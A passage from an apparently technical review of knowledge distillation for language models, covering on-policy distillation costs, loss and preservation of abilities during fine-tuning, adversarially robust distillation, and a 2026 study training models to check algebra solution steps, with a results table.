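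On-policy distillation takes more computing time because the student must generate new text throughout training and the teacher must score it. Some methods reduce this time by collecting the student's text once and storing the teacher's scores. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that one such method performed about as well as ordinary on-policy distillation on mathematics and code, using as little as a quarter of the computing time.

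The teacher's corrections are also more useful in some cases than in others. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues at Apple, 2026) compared the changes that teachers would make to a student with an estimate of the ideal change. The two agreed more closely on the student's wrong answers than on its right ones, where the teacher's signal tended to be noisy. The best set-up depended on the task and on the student's capacity, so a method that works for a large student may not suit a small one.

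### Robustness that was never trained in, or was lost

A student may fail a test because it never learned the behaviour or because later training removed it. A tester can tell which by running the same test on the exact model the developer started from. If both models fail, the behaviour was never there, but if only the student fails, training removed it. The cause remains uncertain for DeepSeek's students because testers may not have compared them with their actual starting models.

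Fine-tuning can remove abilities. Piskorz and colleagues measured their students' average score on seven tests unrelated to the training task. The average changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate, but fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times higher. Students trained with forward KL learned the target task equally well at the lower rate, so the loss was avoidable. The loss was about the same whether the student or the teacher had written the training text, which is evidence against the common belief that on-policy training protects earlier abilities.

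Developers can also try to preserve old behaviour directly. Wang and colleagues added coding prompts to a student model's arithmetic training and used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for those prompts. The student's average on the 2025 AIME rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the original model's 65.8%, and its GSM8K score fell by only 0.2 points. But only five of eight scores on unfamiliar tests improved, and the researchers did not repeat the training to check how much of the change was due to chance.

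If the behaviour is missing for either reason, training that targets it should help even if the model stays the same size. Such training has improved refusals in DeepSeek's students, stated confidence in students trained with CaOPD, and resistance to distracting instructions in Qwen3-4B. Small models can evidently learn these behaviours, at least for the kinds of prompt they were trained on.

Image researchers had tried a version of this years earlier. In Adversarially Robust Distillation (2019), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues altered training images to mislead a small student network, then trained it to give each altered image the probabilities that a robust teacher gave the original. These students resisted attacks better than networks of the same design that had adversarial training without such a teacher. The method needs a robust teacher and new attacks on the student throughout training,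 which adds computation. It also relies on tiny changes to pixels, which have no exact equivalent in text.

### Students trained to check mathematical steps

In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) used distillation to make language models better at checking algebra. They gave three models worked solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. Each model had to decide whether the final answer was right and whether every step was valid, and to find the first wrong step. Some solutions used the usual steps, while others included valid but unnecessary ones, such as doubling both sides first.

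A third of the solutions were fully correct, a third had an error that led to a wrong answer, and a third contained an invalid step but still ended with the right answer. Before extra training, the models judged the usual solutions well but rejected 76–85% of the correct solutions with detours. They seem to have treated unfamiliar steps as errors.

Mazdarani and Toxtli then fine-tuned the models on either program-generated explanations or explanations rewritten by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The second method is a form of off-policy distillation. The researchers kept only the 4,000 examples in which Gemini's explanation agreed with the known correct judgment. The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether all the steps were valid.

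| Model | Solutions | Before | Program's explanations | Gemini's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | usual | 98.24 | 82.13 | 89.63 |
| | with detours | 54.06 | 69.35 | 76.94 |
| Qwen3-14B | usual | 86.48 | 78.33 | 56.30 |
| | with detours | 52.69 | 77.87 | 41.85 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | usual | 96.11 | 72.96 | 98.33 |
| | with detours | 63.43 | 61.02 | 96.76 |

Distillation worked very well for Phi-4-Reasoning, which improved on both kinds of solution. For gpt-oss-20b, it raised accuracy on detours by 23 points but lowered it on the usual solutions by 9. It made Qwen3-14B worse on both, although the program's explanations had helped that model with detours. Mazdarani and Toxtli suggest that Gemini's style of explanation did not suit Qwen's way of reasoning.

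Part of gpt-oss-20b's gain came from becoming more lenient. It accepted 95% of correct solutions with detours, up from 24%, but caught 57% of the invalid steps that led to a right answer, down from 72%. Qwen3-14B became far too lenient and caught only 11% of these invalid steps. A teacher or student who relied on either model would now see fewer false alarms but miss more of these hidden errors.

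When the researchers took a majority vote over seven answers from the original gpt-oss-20b, its accuracy on detours fell from 54% to 31%, so using more computation on each answer did not replace training. Voting helps when a model makes different mistakes each time, but this model tended to repeat the same mistake.

The training set and the tests used the same six kinds of detour, so the gains may not extend to new ones. The study covers only simple linear equations, and the researchers trained each model once. The results show that a student can become more robust, but the researchers did not report how well its teacher, Gemini, judged the solutions, so it is unclear whether the student became as robust as Gemini.
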